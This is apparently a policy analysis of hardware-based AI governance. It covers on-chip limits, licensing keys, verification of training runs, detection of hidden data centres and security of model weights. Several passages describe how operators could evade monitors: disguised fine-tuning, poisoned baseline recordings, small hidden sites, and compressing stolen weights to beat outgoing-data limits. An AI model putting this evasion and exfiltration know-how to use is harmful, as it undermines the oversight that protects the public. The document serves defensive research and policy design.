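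Petrie and Aarne would build the first version into the network card that connects a server to the rest of the data centre, because outside companies can make replacement cards, and Amazon already uses its own. The card would have to read the chips' memory to monitor data that never leave the server, and a sophisticated owner might be able to falsify those readings.

A guarantee processor could not judge what someone intends to do with a result. For example, a search for software flaws looks the same whether the user wants to fix them or exploit them.

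### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof

A tamper-evident case shows that someone has opened it, while a tamper-proof case either keeps the limit working despite any attack or destroys the chip before the limit fails. A memo on flexHEGs from Yoshua Bengio's website (2024) required the tamper-proof standard, with no technically viable way around the checks. Under the 2025 reports, tamper evidence is enough where the aim is only to verify past computing.

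Tamper evidence should be enough for most companies. A company has known premises, employees who might report cheating and a business to lose, so seals, cameras and occasional inspections would make cheating risky. If a company had opened 1% of its chips, an inspector who examined 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one opened chip.

A criminal group would never let inspectors in to find a broken seal, so its chips have to stop working by themselves. Defeating the protection also has to cost more than the chips are worth. Petrie's security blocks should stop a secret project with a billion dollars from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Such a project could spend up to $100,000 per chip, four times a typical purchase price.

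Tamper evidence can expose a state that cheats secretly, if the state admits inspectors. If a state openly breaks an agreement, expels the inspectors and keeps the chips, only a mechanism that disables the chips can help, and the state then has years and the best laboratories to defeat it. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat the best protective cases available today, though the cost per chip is hard to estimate.

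Companies have protected small cryptographic processors with secure cases for decades, but an AI chip is much harder to enclose. It can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so the case has to let air or liquid through while keeping tools out. The case also has to allow for repairs. If 0.45% of chips need replacing each year, as at the American supercomputing centre in the earlier study, a sealed rack of 72 chips has about a 28% chance of at least one failure in its first year. Manufacturers could include spare chips so that nobody has to open the rack.

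CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) recommends making chips tamper-evident first and working towards tamper-proof designs in later generations. This seems sensible, because even tamper-evident chips would deter most companies from tampering and make international inspections more useful.

### Prototypes, funding and the cost of finishing

Most of these designs, including on-chip meters, still exist only on paper. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use in detail, which can help identify the type of work the chip is doing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab* expected to publish its first design in late 2026 and to support test systems later.

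Some of the parts are further along in development. Halfacree's *The COSMIC Project Aims to Deliver a CHERI-Powered Open Source Secure Enclave* describes a three-year project with British government partners to build a protected area for chips by 2028. Engineers could adapt something like it for a guarantee processor, although that isn't the project's purpose.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research, commissioned the flexHEG reports. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* invites researchers to apply for grants. CNAS (2024) suggested that in the United States, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the standards institute NIST could become important funders.

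Petrie and Aarne estimate that outside researchers could develop a working flexHEG for $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for the separate projects add up to 42 to 92 person-years, and more for the most sophisticated checks. At $400,000 per person-year, that work would cost $17 million to $37 million, before the cost of making test chips and fitting everything into real servers.

### How quickly coverage would grow

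Ansari cites a timeline of 18 months to four years to develop the features and about four more years for them to spread. Petrie and Aarne give a similar timeline, with one to four years to change all the leading chip designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips are no longer useful for frontier development. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the process would end between late 2030 and late 2034. Retrofitted network cards or new firmware might take only two to four years if they worked easily with existing servers.

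The spread depends mainly on how fast the world's stock of AI compute grows. If it grows g-fold each year and nobody retires old chips, then n years after the first protected chips ship:

**Share of compute with the limit = 1 − 1 ÷ gⁿ**

The table assumes that protected chips start shipping in January 2029. Production has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. The last column shows what would happen if the largest designer supplied two thirds of new compute and was the only one to adopt the limit.

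| End of year | All new chips, 2.5-fold growth | All new chips, 1.5-fold growth | Two thirds of new chips, 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 60% | 33% | 40% |
| 2030 | 84% | 56% | 56% |
| 2031 | 94% | 70% | 62% |
| 2032 | 97% | 80% | 65% |

Built-in limits spread faster when chip production grows rapidly, because new chips soon outnumber old ones. After a few years, the number of manufacturers that include the limits matters more than the growth rate.

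Even 94% coverage would leave much compute unrestricted. The 22 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 could carry out about 680 simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each. On-chip limits can restrain people who want to train models much larger than today's, but they do little about anyone satisfied with the current size. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) favors hardware controls over restrictions on downloadable models, but lists old hardware among the problems of the transition.

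### Who can switch the chips off

Whoever controls the licensing key could shut down a competitor's data centre or most of a country's AI services. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system for controlling compute would have "significant potential for abuse". They would reduce this danger by requiring several governments, each with its own key, to approve any rule.

Shared keys protect better against new restrictions than against a refusal to renew licences. If a new rule needs signatures from four of five governments, no government can impose it alone. But if renewing a licence also needs four signatures, any two governments can stop every chip by refusing to sign. If renewals needed only two, it would take four refusals to stop the chips, but a thief would need only two keys to renew licences. The system could require more signatures for new restrictions than for renewals.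 The governments would also have to be independent of each other, since five close allies would do little to reassure a country outside their alliance.

Open designs would make it harder to hide an off-switch. Outside experts could study the plans for the guarantee processor and compare them with scans of randomly chosen chips. Each AI chip could also have three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority.

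Narrow rules limit what the keyholders can do. The hardware could permanently allow certain uses, such as work on small clusters, so that no later update could block them, but then nobody could repair a security flaw in that permanent part without the owners' cooperation. Governments could also use the system only for verification, which would give them information but no new power to stop a chip.

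American lawmakers seem to prefer narrow rules. The Chip Security Act doesn't require a kill switch, and CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft bill that would ban features that disable chips without due process. A licence that automatically stops a chip when its allowance runs out would need to give the owner a fair way to appeal before then.

### Sabotage

An attacker could permanently disable chips that depend on licensing keys by destroying every copy of the keys, or stop the chips for days by blocking the delivery of licences. If 2 million chips rent for $2 an hour each, a one-day stoppage would cost $96 million, not counting the harm to hospitals or other services that relied on the chips.

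Petrie recommends keeping backup keys in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and issuing licences that last long enough for a broken connection to be restored. Longer licences make accidents less disruptive, but they also give a rule-breaker more time before the chips shut down.

A mechanism that destroys chips when someone opens the case could also go off by mistake. If that destroyed 0.1% of 2 million chips each year, at $25,000 per chip, the annual loss would be $50 million. Petrie and colleagues would keep the mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely, but a faulty sensor could still set it off.

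### Lost sales and old chips

Foreign buyers have more reason to avoid a chip that the US government can switch off than one it can only locate. CNAS proposes addressing this by rewarding chipmakers with access to export markets. For example, the government could promise not to extend controls to new countries, or it could relax its policy on lower-risk customers in China.

That offer is probably less valuable to China now than in 2024, because BIS already considers some H200 sales there case by case, and Beijing distrusts chips that Americans might control. It could be more persuasive in Southeast Asia, where BIS could waive its new export-licence requirement for chips that stop working when their offline licences expire.

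Adding limits to existing chips is harder than building them into new ones. A manufacturer can offer new firmware, but a smuggler won't install it. Petrie suggests requiring the update for warranties or for easier approval of future purchases, which would influence only owners who deal openly with the manufacturer. Limits can also be added with hardware, but an owner can remove an add-on card more easily than a circuit inside the chip.

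### What to deploy now and what to research

Only firmware licences could plausibly be in use within a year or so. The first column below assumes that BIS requires them on exported chips to make smuggling less useful. The second column covers a $50 million research programme on guarantee processors, which governments might use from 2031 to 2035 to limit dangerous training by developers and states. All the inputs are judgements, and R is 1 in each year.

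| | Firmware licences now | Research on guarantee processors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the risk that depends on this compute (S) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Coverage (C) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chance of preventing or noticing a violation in time (D) | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Chance that someone then stops the harm (A) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Yearly benefit if it works, after new risks | 0.024 | 0.084 |
| Years of benefit | 1 | 5 |
| Chance that it is ready in time and governments use it | 0.6 | 0.04 |
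| Expected benefit | 0.014 | 0.017 |
| Cost | $207 million | $50 million |
| Benefit per $10 million | 0.0007 | 0.0034 |

New risks cancel half the benefit of both licences and guarantee processors. The reduction reflects the doubts already discussed about denying chips to China, in the case of licences, and the danger that governments will abuse their power over compute, in the case of guarantee processors.

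A is high for licences because they stop a smuggled chip without a prosecution or a raid. D is only 0.5 because smugglers could apply for licences under false names and firmware offers limited protection against physical attacks. Of the cost, $82 million is for firmware, officials, compliance by 500 operators and an occasional outage. The other $125 million is lost profit, assuming that 5% of 2 million sales fall through and chipmakers find other buyers for 90% of those chips. If they found no other buyers, the return would fall to about 0.0001.

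Firmware licences therefore look like worse value than location checks that can block a buyer's next delivery, which scored 0.0026. The licences would make more sense added to those checks. BIS could renew a chip's licence only after the chip had passed a location check, and the same officials could run both systems.

The low chance that guarantee processors will be used, 0.04, is the product of three guesses. The programme raises the chance of a working design by 0.5, the design has a 0.4 chance of arriving in time, and governments then have a 0.2 chance of adopting it. The research return also excludes the cost of installation. If the processors added 2% to the price of 5 million chips a year, installation would cost $2.5 billion a year. With a 0.04 chance of use, the expected cost over five years would be $500 million, which would reduce the return to about 0.0003.

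The higher figure is more relevant to a research funder, because governments could decide later whether to install the limits, once they knew more about the danger and the hardware.

The tamper-evident case is a good place to start. Petrie and Aarne expect it to take two to ten person-years, or about $1 million to $4 million, and inspectors could use it even if nobody finished a guarantee processor. A public prize for finding security flaws in existing AI chips, which CNAS also recommends, would show how much protection the firmware designs can offer.

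## Checking what data centres run and finding hidden ones

Guarantee processors could one day certify what a chip has computed, but nobody sells one yet. For now, an auditor who doubts a developer's account of its training, or a government that doubts a rival's, has to check that account from outside. They need to confirm that the declared data centres did the work their owners describe and that there are no large undeclared ones.

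### Saved weights and partial reruns

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to test a declaration about training without exposing the developer's secrets. It combines records from the chips, records from the developer and random inspections:

1. At random moments, about once every ten days, each chip's firmware copies the part of the model's weights that is in its memory.
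2. The firmware calculates a hash of the copy, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single number. It saves the hash for inspectors, and the developer keeps the copy.
3. The developer also keeps a transcript of each training run: the data in the order the model received them, the settings, and full copies of the weights at regular intervals.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the hashes.
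5. For each hash, the developer supplies a transcript that leads to those weights. Inspectors rerun a few short stretches of the training and see whether they get the same results.

The copies have to be made at random times because a developer that knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each one. The reruns happen on a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Inspectors learn whether the transcript passed, but never see the data or the weights.

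Repeating all of a training run would cost as much as the original, but repeating 1% of a 10²⁶ FLOP run would cost about $0.7 million at 2024 rental prices.

Small hardware differences build up and keep a rerun from matching the original exactly, so inspectors have to accept a near match. Researchers have also built false transcripts that passed an earlier version of the test, and Shavit leaves a provably secure version to future research. One defence is to make the developer commit to its data and settings before training starts, when it can't yet know which weights the chips will save. This defence is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, because much of the training data doesn't exist until the model produces it.

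The method also depends on firmware that the owner can't secretly replace. Firmware can't easily distinguish model training from a climate simulation, so Shavit would exempt some chips from saving weights. A developer that wanted to cheat would train on those chips.

### How many chips to inspect

If a fraction f of the chips hold evidence of undeclared work and inspectors examine n chips at random, then:

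**Chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ**

If 1% of a data centre's chips took part, 300 checks will find at least one of them 95% of the time, as in the search for opened chips. If only 0.1% took part, inspectors need about 3,000 checks for the same result. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the data centre.

A run of about 10²⁵ FLOP, spread over a year, would occupy about 314 H100s at peak speed. Shavit calculates that inspectors would need about seven checks a year to have a 90% chance of catching such a run if the owner had 1,000 chips, 771 if it had 100,000, and 77,000 if it had 10 million. These odds apply only to runs of at least twice the legal limit, because weights saved before a run passes the limit don't show a violation.

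Several companies could each contribute a few chips to a secret training run, so an international inspectorate would have to sample chips from the whole world's stock. Shavit estimates that detecting runs of 10²⁵ FLOP this way would take 232 inspectors, if each checked 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

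That estimate assumed the world's stock of AI chips was equal to about 30 million H100s, and the real stock has probably passed that. If the stock keeps growing about 2.5-fold a year, the number of inspectors would have to grow as fast to catch runs of the same size. Looking only for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP would take a tenth as many inspectors.

### Proving that declared work happened

An operator could claim that a data centre is answering users' questions while using it to train a model, so inspectors also need to check inference. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that a rerun on Nvidia chips can reproduce a model's output exactly, without slowing the original work. The operator has to record the type of chip, the exact weights and how it divided the work among chips, and has to avoid one class of operations whose results vary. Because the match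 is exact, a cheating operator has no margin of error to exploit. Checking a random sample takes only tens to hundreds of ordinary processors, however large the operator is.

Cryptographic proofs would let an inspector confirm a computation without repeating it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that takes milliseconds instead of minutes but doesn't cover training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured how much computation proofs require for inference, for fine-tuning a small add-on to a model, and for small-scale training, all of which are far smaller than a frontier training run. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to check fine-tuning with less computation, by dividing it into blocks that a customer can recompute separately and in parallel.

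Reruns and proofs can show that the declared work happened, but ruling out other work on the same chips requires measuring the chips or the building.

### Telling training from other work

Ansari reports that classifiers trained on records from the MIT Supercloud, a computing cluster, recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. The classifiers used signs such as power draw, network traffic and memory activity.

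Even an accurate classifier gives mostly false alarms if large training runs are rare. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 jobs, 1% of them are large training runs, and the classifier is wrong 5% of the time in both directions:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 large training runs | 95 | 5 |
| 9,900 other jobs | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are correct. Applying a second test with the same error rate to the flagged jobs would leave about 90 correct alarms and 25 false ones, so 78% would be correct. This works only if the two tests' errors are unrelated, which they probably wouldn't be if both tests were based on power draw.

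The Supercloud figure also came from users who had no reason to hide anything. Four papers tested monitoring methods against operators who might hide their work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that chips already collect, so its method didn't slow the chips. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) put a current probe on the power supply of one Nvidia H200. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) also used a probe on an H200 but trained its monitor only on permitted work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated one meter for a whole data centre.

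| Test | Ordinary training | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, nine chip types | 98% accuracy | Detection as low as 43% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, one chip | 97% accuracy | At least 99% for three disguises, 48–88% for the hardest |
| Kimpson, one chip | At least 99.9% of five-second samples | All 188 hidden episodes |
| Kimpson and colleagues, simulated data centre | At least 96% of five-minute samples | At least 87% of runs within a day |

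Of the disguises tested, a little fine-tuning mixed into other work was the hardest to detect with the first two methods. Gargiulo and Kulp raised their detection rate to at least 98% by adding a second test for each update to the weights. Rahman and Tajdari's readings are the cheapest to collect but the easiest to fake, because the operator controls the software that reports them.

Kimpson's monitor flags anything that doesn't resemble the declared work, so inspectors don't have to anticipate every disguise. But an operator can corrupt the recordings that define normal work. In one test, adding 18 five-second samples of training to 340 samples of permitted work completely hid one kind of secret training, and the monitor raised no extra alarms to reveal the problem. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings and regularly test the monitor with training they arrange themselves.

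That monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip. At the same rate, separate monitors on 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so a large data centre would need a way to combine their results.

### One meter for a whole building

Metering the whole building avoids much of this problem. In large training runs, the chips compute at high power and then exchange results at lower power, repeating this cycle about once a second. Kimpson and colleagues found that a meter taking two readings a second could track the cycle even as its timing drifted.

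Only one of the eight disguises tested, extreme variation in the work done per cycle, defeated the tracker. It hid up to 73% of five-minute samples, but in small-scale training it also raised the compute needed for the same result by 93–267%. A developer that needed two to four times as much compute would lose much of the advantage of cheating.

When the tracker combined a full day of readings, its false-alarm rate was 0.1%. Across 300 data centres, that would be about one false alarm every three days, which a small team could investigate. The main doubt is whether the simulation resembles a real data centre, where other work can follow a similar rhythm.

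Power draw is much worse at showing how much computing took place, because the energy per operation depends on the data, the number format and the chip's voltage. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this on Nvidia A100s. In the worst case, power readings alone couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work can use a faster number format.

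The bound fell to 5.9% under much stricter conditions, including reruns of the declared work at a known operating point. If that bound held for 100,000 H100s, hidden work could still reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 20 days, or 10²⁶ FLOP in about six and a half months.

Inspectors could also check the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that hashes all of this traffic. The operator stores the traffic itself, and inspectors can later demand random pieces to check by rerunning the computation.

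The gateway would also remove messages hidden in the timing and headers of the traffic. It wouldn't stop secret training, but it would make it hard to send the trained model's weights out over the network. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying the weights out on a disk. Nobody has built a gateway like this yet, though its designers expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

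### Layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines such methods into six layers. Each layer could in principle verify a whole agreement, so the others provide backup if one fails.

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of what each chip did | A flawed chip may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data that chips exchange | The best version needs redesigned hardware |
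| Physical sensors and reruns | Power draw, compared with declared work | Small violations fall within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Interviews | Inconsistent accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, informants | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

Inspectors have to answer four questions at every layer: whether the declared work happened as described, whether it followed the rules, whether declared data centres did anything else, and whether there are undeclared ones. A cheat will break the rules where inspectors are least likely to notice. If they would catch 95% of violations at declared sites but only 30% at hidden ones, a rational cheat will use a hidden site and face a 30% risk of being caught, which better meters at the declared sites won't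 change.

Governments could use reports from staff sooner than any other method of verification. If 300 people knew about a secret project and each had a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a year, the chance of at least one report would be 78%. With 30 people it would be 14%. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, but Baker and colleagues warn that AI could reduce the number of people a project needs. A government hiding a project can also make reports less likely by choosing loyal staff and watching them closely.

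The technical layers need more work before states can rely on them. Baker and colleagues outline a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but they expect that cheats could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. The strongest versions might also need a device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions.

### Finding undeclared sites

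*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcing an AI agreement into three problems: stopping violations at monitored sites, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. The paper argues that the first two are manageable, because governments can shut down a monitored site as a last resort and only a few factories make advanced chips. If governments track all new chips, they need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement starts.

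Hidden sites get much harder to find as they get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite searches stop working below about 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They call the point at which a measure stops working its "enforcement breaking point". The training times below assume chips run at 40% of peak speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What might reveal the site | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
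|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant and power supply | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment too large for the building | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost nothing, as it fits in a 12-metre container | 8 years | 79 years |

Whether this breaking point matters depends on the treaty's limit. If the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, a site too small for satellites to find would usually take years to break it. But the strict limits proposed so far range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could reach 10²⁴ in about a month, so satellites wouldn't be enough to enforce the lowest limit. Better algorithms will also make any fixed limit less protective, as a later section explains.

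The 10-megawatt figure is based on one test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four of those, between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Software that finds half of all small sites would miss all four about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort, or secret intelligence methods, might find smaller sites.

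A government that hides its data centres would be harder to catch. Scher and Thiergart (2025) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that ordinary satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. Infrared images might help, since data centres may stay at a steady temperature all day. Electricity records would show a constant load, but smelters and cryptocurrency mines have one too, and a rival state could refuse to share the records.

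A state might also hide data centres underground or underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated how easy underwater sites would be to detect. It also says it is unclear whether they could be large enough for frontier training. Few companies have experience of building them, so a state might have to tell outsiders about a secret site.

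Counting chips gives a rough limit on what could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

If those chips were equivalent to a million H100s, they could complete a run of Grok 4's size in about two weeks. At one site they would draw about as much power as the largest known data centre, so a cheat would more likely spread them over a hundred sites of 10,000 each and accept slower training. Even the 15.7 million chips with known owners would need inspections, because knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is or what it is doing.

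### Inspectors or instruments

Permanent inspectors could start work soonest. A data centre needs about ten inspectors to keep two on duty day and night. A treaty covering 300 sites would therefore need about 3,000, more than ten times as many as the IAEA had. At $240,000 per inspector, that would cost about $720 million a year. The inspectors could easily confirm that a cluster was switched off, but not what a running cluster was computing.

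Instruments could cost about a third as much. Suppose meters, network gateways and maintenance cost $500,000 a year per site, or $150 million for 300 sites. Shavit's 232 travelling inspectors would add about $56 million, and trusted clusters and analysts might add $44 million, bringing the total to $250 million a year.

These savings would disappear if the checks slowed the chips even slightly. At $2 an hour, renting 22 million H100-equivalents for a year would cost about $385 billion, so a 1% slowdown would cost almost $4 billion, more than five times the cost of the permanent inspectors. Power meters, existing chip readings and exact reruns of inference are therefore much more promising than methods that make every chip stop and save its memory.

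Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at their Shenzhen meeting, but the United States and China have announced no limit on training runs, no duty to declare data centres and no right to inspect them. At present, the two countries therefore have no agreement that instruments for checking data centres could help enforce, though domestic regulators could use many of them.

### The safety return on audits and treaties

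The estimates below are judgements, with R equal to 1 in each year. The domestic column covers adding technical audits to the EU's existing reporting rules, to deal with law-abiding developers that take too much risk. The treaty column covers rival states and assumes they have already agreed to limit training. The last column covers a research programme to get the instruments ready in case rival states reach such an agreement.

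| | Domestic audits | Treaty checks, once agreed | Research for a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the risk that depends on this compute (S) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Coverage (C) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance of preventing or noticing a violation in time (D) | 0.15 more than now | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that someone then stops the harm (A) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Yearly benefit after new risks | 0.032 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
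| Years of benefit | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Chance that the work leads to use (p) | 1 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Expected benefit | 0.032 | 0.08 | 0.024 |
| Cost | $60 million | $250 million | $30 million |
| Benefit per $10 million | 0.0054 | 0.0032 | 0.008 |

The cost estimate for domestic audits is based on $3 million for each of 20 developers, enough for five auditors per developer plus reruns and storage. The improvement in D is small because these developers mostly tell the truth already. Unlike checks of cloud records, the audits would also cover developers' own data centres.

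Treaty inspections create new risks that cancel half the benefit, because they can leak secrets and give the inspecting governments power over a rival's industry. C is 0.8 because some countries with many chips might not sign. D is only 0.5 because a state could hide a site. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, D might be 0.1, which would cut the return on treaty checks to about 0.0006.

For research, p is based on the assumptions that the programme raises the chance of having workable instruments in time by 0.3 and that governments have a 0.2 chance of agreeing to use them. Multiplying these gives a 0.06 chance of use. The cost excludes running the treaty. Including that expense, weighted by the 0.06 chance, would add $75 million over five years and reduce the return to about 0.0023.

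The three returns are too close to rank, but domestic audits don't depend on a treaty, so they could start first. A useful pilot would put a power meter on one real training cluster and invite an outside team to try to hide a training run from the meter. This would test the main assumption behind the simulated results. If it cost $2 million, it would use less than a tenth of the research budget.

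## Protecting model weights in data centres

Checks on data centres can reveal an unauthorised training run, but someone who steals a finished model avoids every control on training and most of the cost of training it.

RAND (2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens. A thief who spent 1% of the training cost on running the model could generate about 156 billion tokens, or more than 100 billion words. Gekker and colleagues add that a little further training can remove a model's safeguards, so a stolen copy may help with requests that the original would refuse.

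Two well-known leaks of model weights happened without anyone breaking into a data centre. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online soon after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of one of its models. Some intrusions at technology companies have exposed only part of what the company held. In 2022, for example, hackers took some of Microsoft's source code, but Microsoft said they didn't reach customer data.

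### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to attack a system that holds weights, and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) based on which attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, logs of all sensitive access |
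| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Output limits enforced by hardware, confidential computing, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, verified hardware, eight layers |

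Strong protection in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. If a company encrypts its main copy but leaves a second one on a less secure server, a thief will take the second. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

### Fewer people with access

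A thief could bribe, threaten or impersonate anyone who can copy the weights. If each person with that access had a 0.1% chance of helping a thief in a given year, a company with 1,000 of them would face a 63% chance that at least one did so that year. With 50 people, the chance would be about 5%. Requiring two people to approve each access reduces the risk further, because a thief then needs two accomplices.

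Some of RAND's experts wanted companies to cut the number of people who can access the weights to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical. A restricted interface eases this conflict because most researchers only need to run or measure a model, which they can do through the interface without having a copy of the weights.

### Limits on outgoing data

Weights make a very large file, so a limit on how fast data can leave a building slows any theft over the network, however the thief got in. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. At 1 megabit per second, sending it takes:

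**8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 8 million seconds ≈ 93 days**

The delay gives defenders time to notice the theft, but compressing the weights shortens it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) argues that thieves could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100, because they can repair the damage later with further training. The last column below assumes that defenders have a 1% chance of noticing the theft each day.

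| Compression | Data to send | Time at 1 megabit per second | Chance that the thief finishes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 terabyte | 93 days | 39% |
| 16-fold | 62.5 gigabytes | 5.8 days | 94% |
| 100-fold | 10 gigabytes | 22 hours | 99% |

The evidence for such extreme compression is mixed. The 16-fold figure comes from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, which lost 1.6% of its accuracy on a standard knowledge test. A model with 7 billion parameters, which had much less training to repair the damage from compression, scored 48.5% on that test, compared with about 70% uncompressed. The case for 100-fold compression rests largely on how closely the compressed weights of larger models matched the originals, rather than on how well those models worked. Companies may also already store their weights in a compact form, which would leave less room for further compression. Even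 so, it would be unwise to count on 93 days.

The other problem is that legitimate traffic could carry stolen weights. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user of a text service receives ten pages a day, or about 30 kilobytes. A service with 100 million such users sends an average of about 280 megabits per second, enough to carry a terabyte in eight hours. A thief can't take over all of that traffic without interrupting the service. If 1% of it could carry stolen data, the theft would take 33 days, or about two days with 16-fold compression. Half an hour of speech a day at 64 kilobits per second requires nearly 500 times as much data as the ten pages of text.

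RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about these limits. Some called them incredibly useful and easy to live with, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Much of this disagreement may come from the different uses they had in mind. A research cluster can probably work with a tight limit, but a popular voice service can't.

Companies can tighten the limit on outgoing data without cutting off customers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that text compresses much better than weights do, so a company that compresses its outgoing text can set a lower limit. The most capable model could also give only very short answers to a weaker model, which would write the full reply. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends letting a message leave only if it matches an incoming request, and checking that the model produced it.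 The exact reruns proposed for treaty inspectors could help with that check.

None of these measures stops someone from carrying out a disk that holds the weights. Brown and colleagues also tested watermarks, which are hidden patterns in the weights that identify their owner, and found them cheap and reasonably robust. A watermark could deter a company from selling a product based on a stolen model, but it would not deter a military from running the model in secret.

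### Keeping weights encrypted while a model runs

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing keeps them encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the chip:

1. The chip sends an attestation of its identity and software.
2. A separate key server compares the attestation with a list of approved chips and software.
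3. If they match, the server releases the key to the protected area.
4. The chip decrypts the weights there and encrypts whatever it sends out.

With confidential computing, an administrator who controls the rest of the machine sees only encrypted data. This matters to developers that rent their chips, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. RAND's experts overwhelmingly considered it the right next step, although it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024. Gekker and colleagues report that both developers are now working with their cloud providers to bring it into everyday use.

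Current chips don't meet the needs of the highest security level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) notes that some protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor, and that manufacturers don't promise protection against physical attacks. Software operations that were approved individually might also leak data when combined. Fixing these problems requires changes to chip design that take years, so developers need to press chipmakers for them early.

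A proposed device called a secure weight module would go further by storing the weights and doing all the computing with them inside a tamper-resistant case, much as banks keep cryptographic keys in sealed hardware. It would accept only a few commands and have no operating system to attack. Gekker and colleagues suggest a target of less than 10% performance loss, but nobody has built a module to test this. They cite estimates of 18 months to four years to develop a case that can resist attacks by states. Such a case faces the same problems as the tamper-proof cases for on-chip limits. The complete module is probably several years away.

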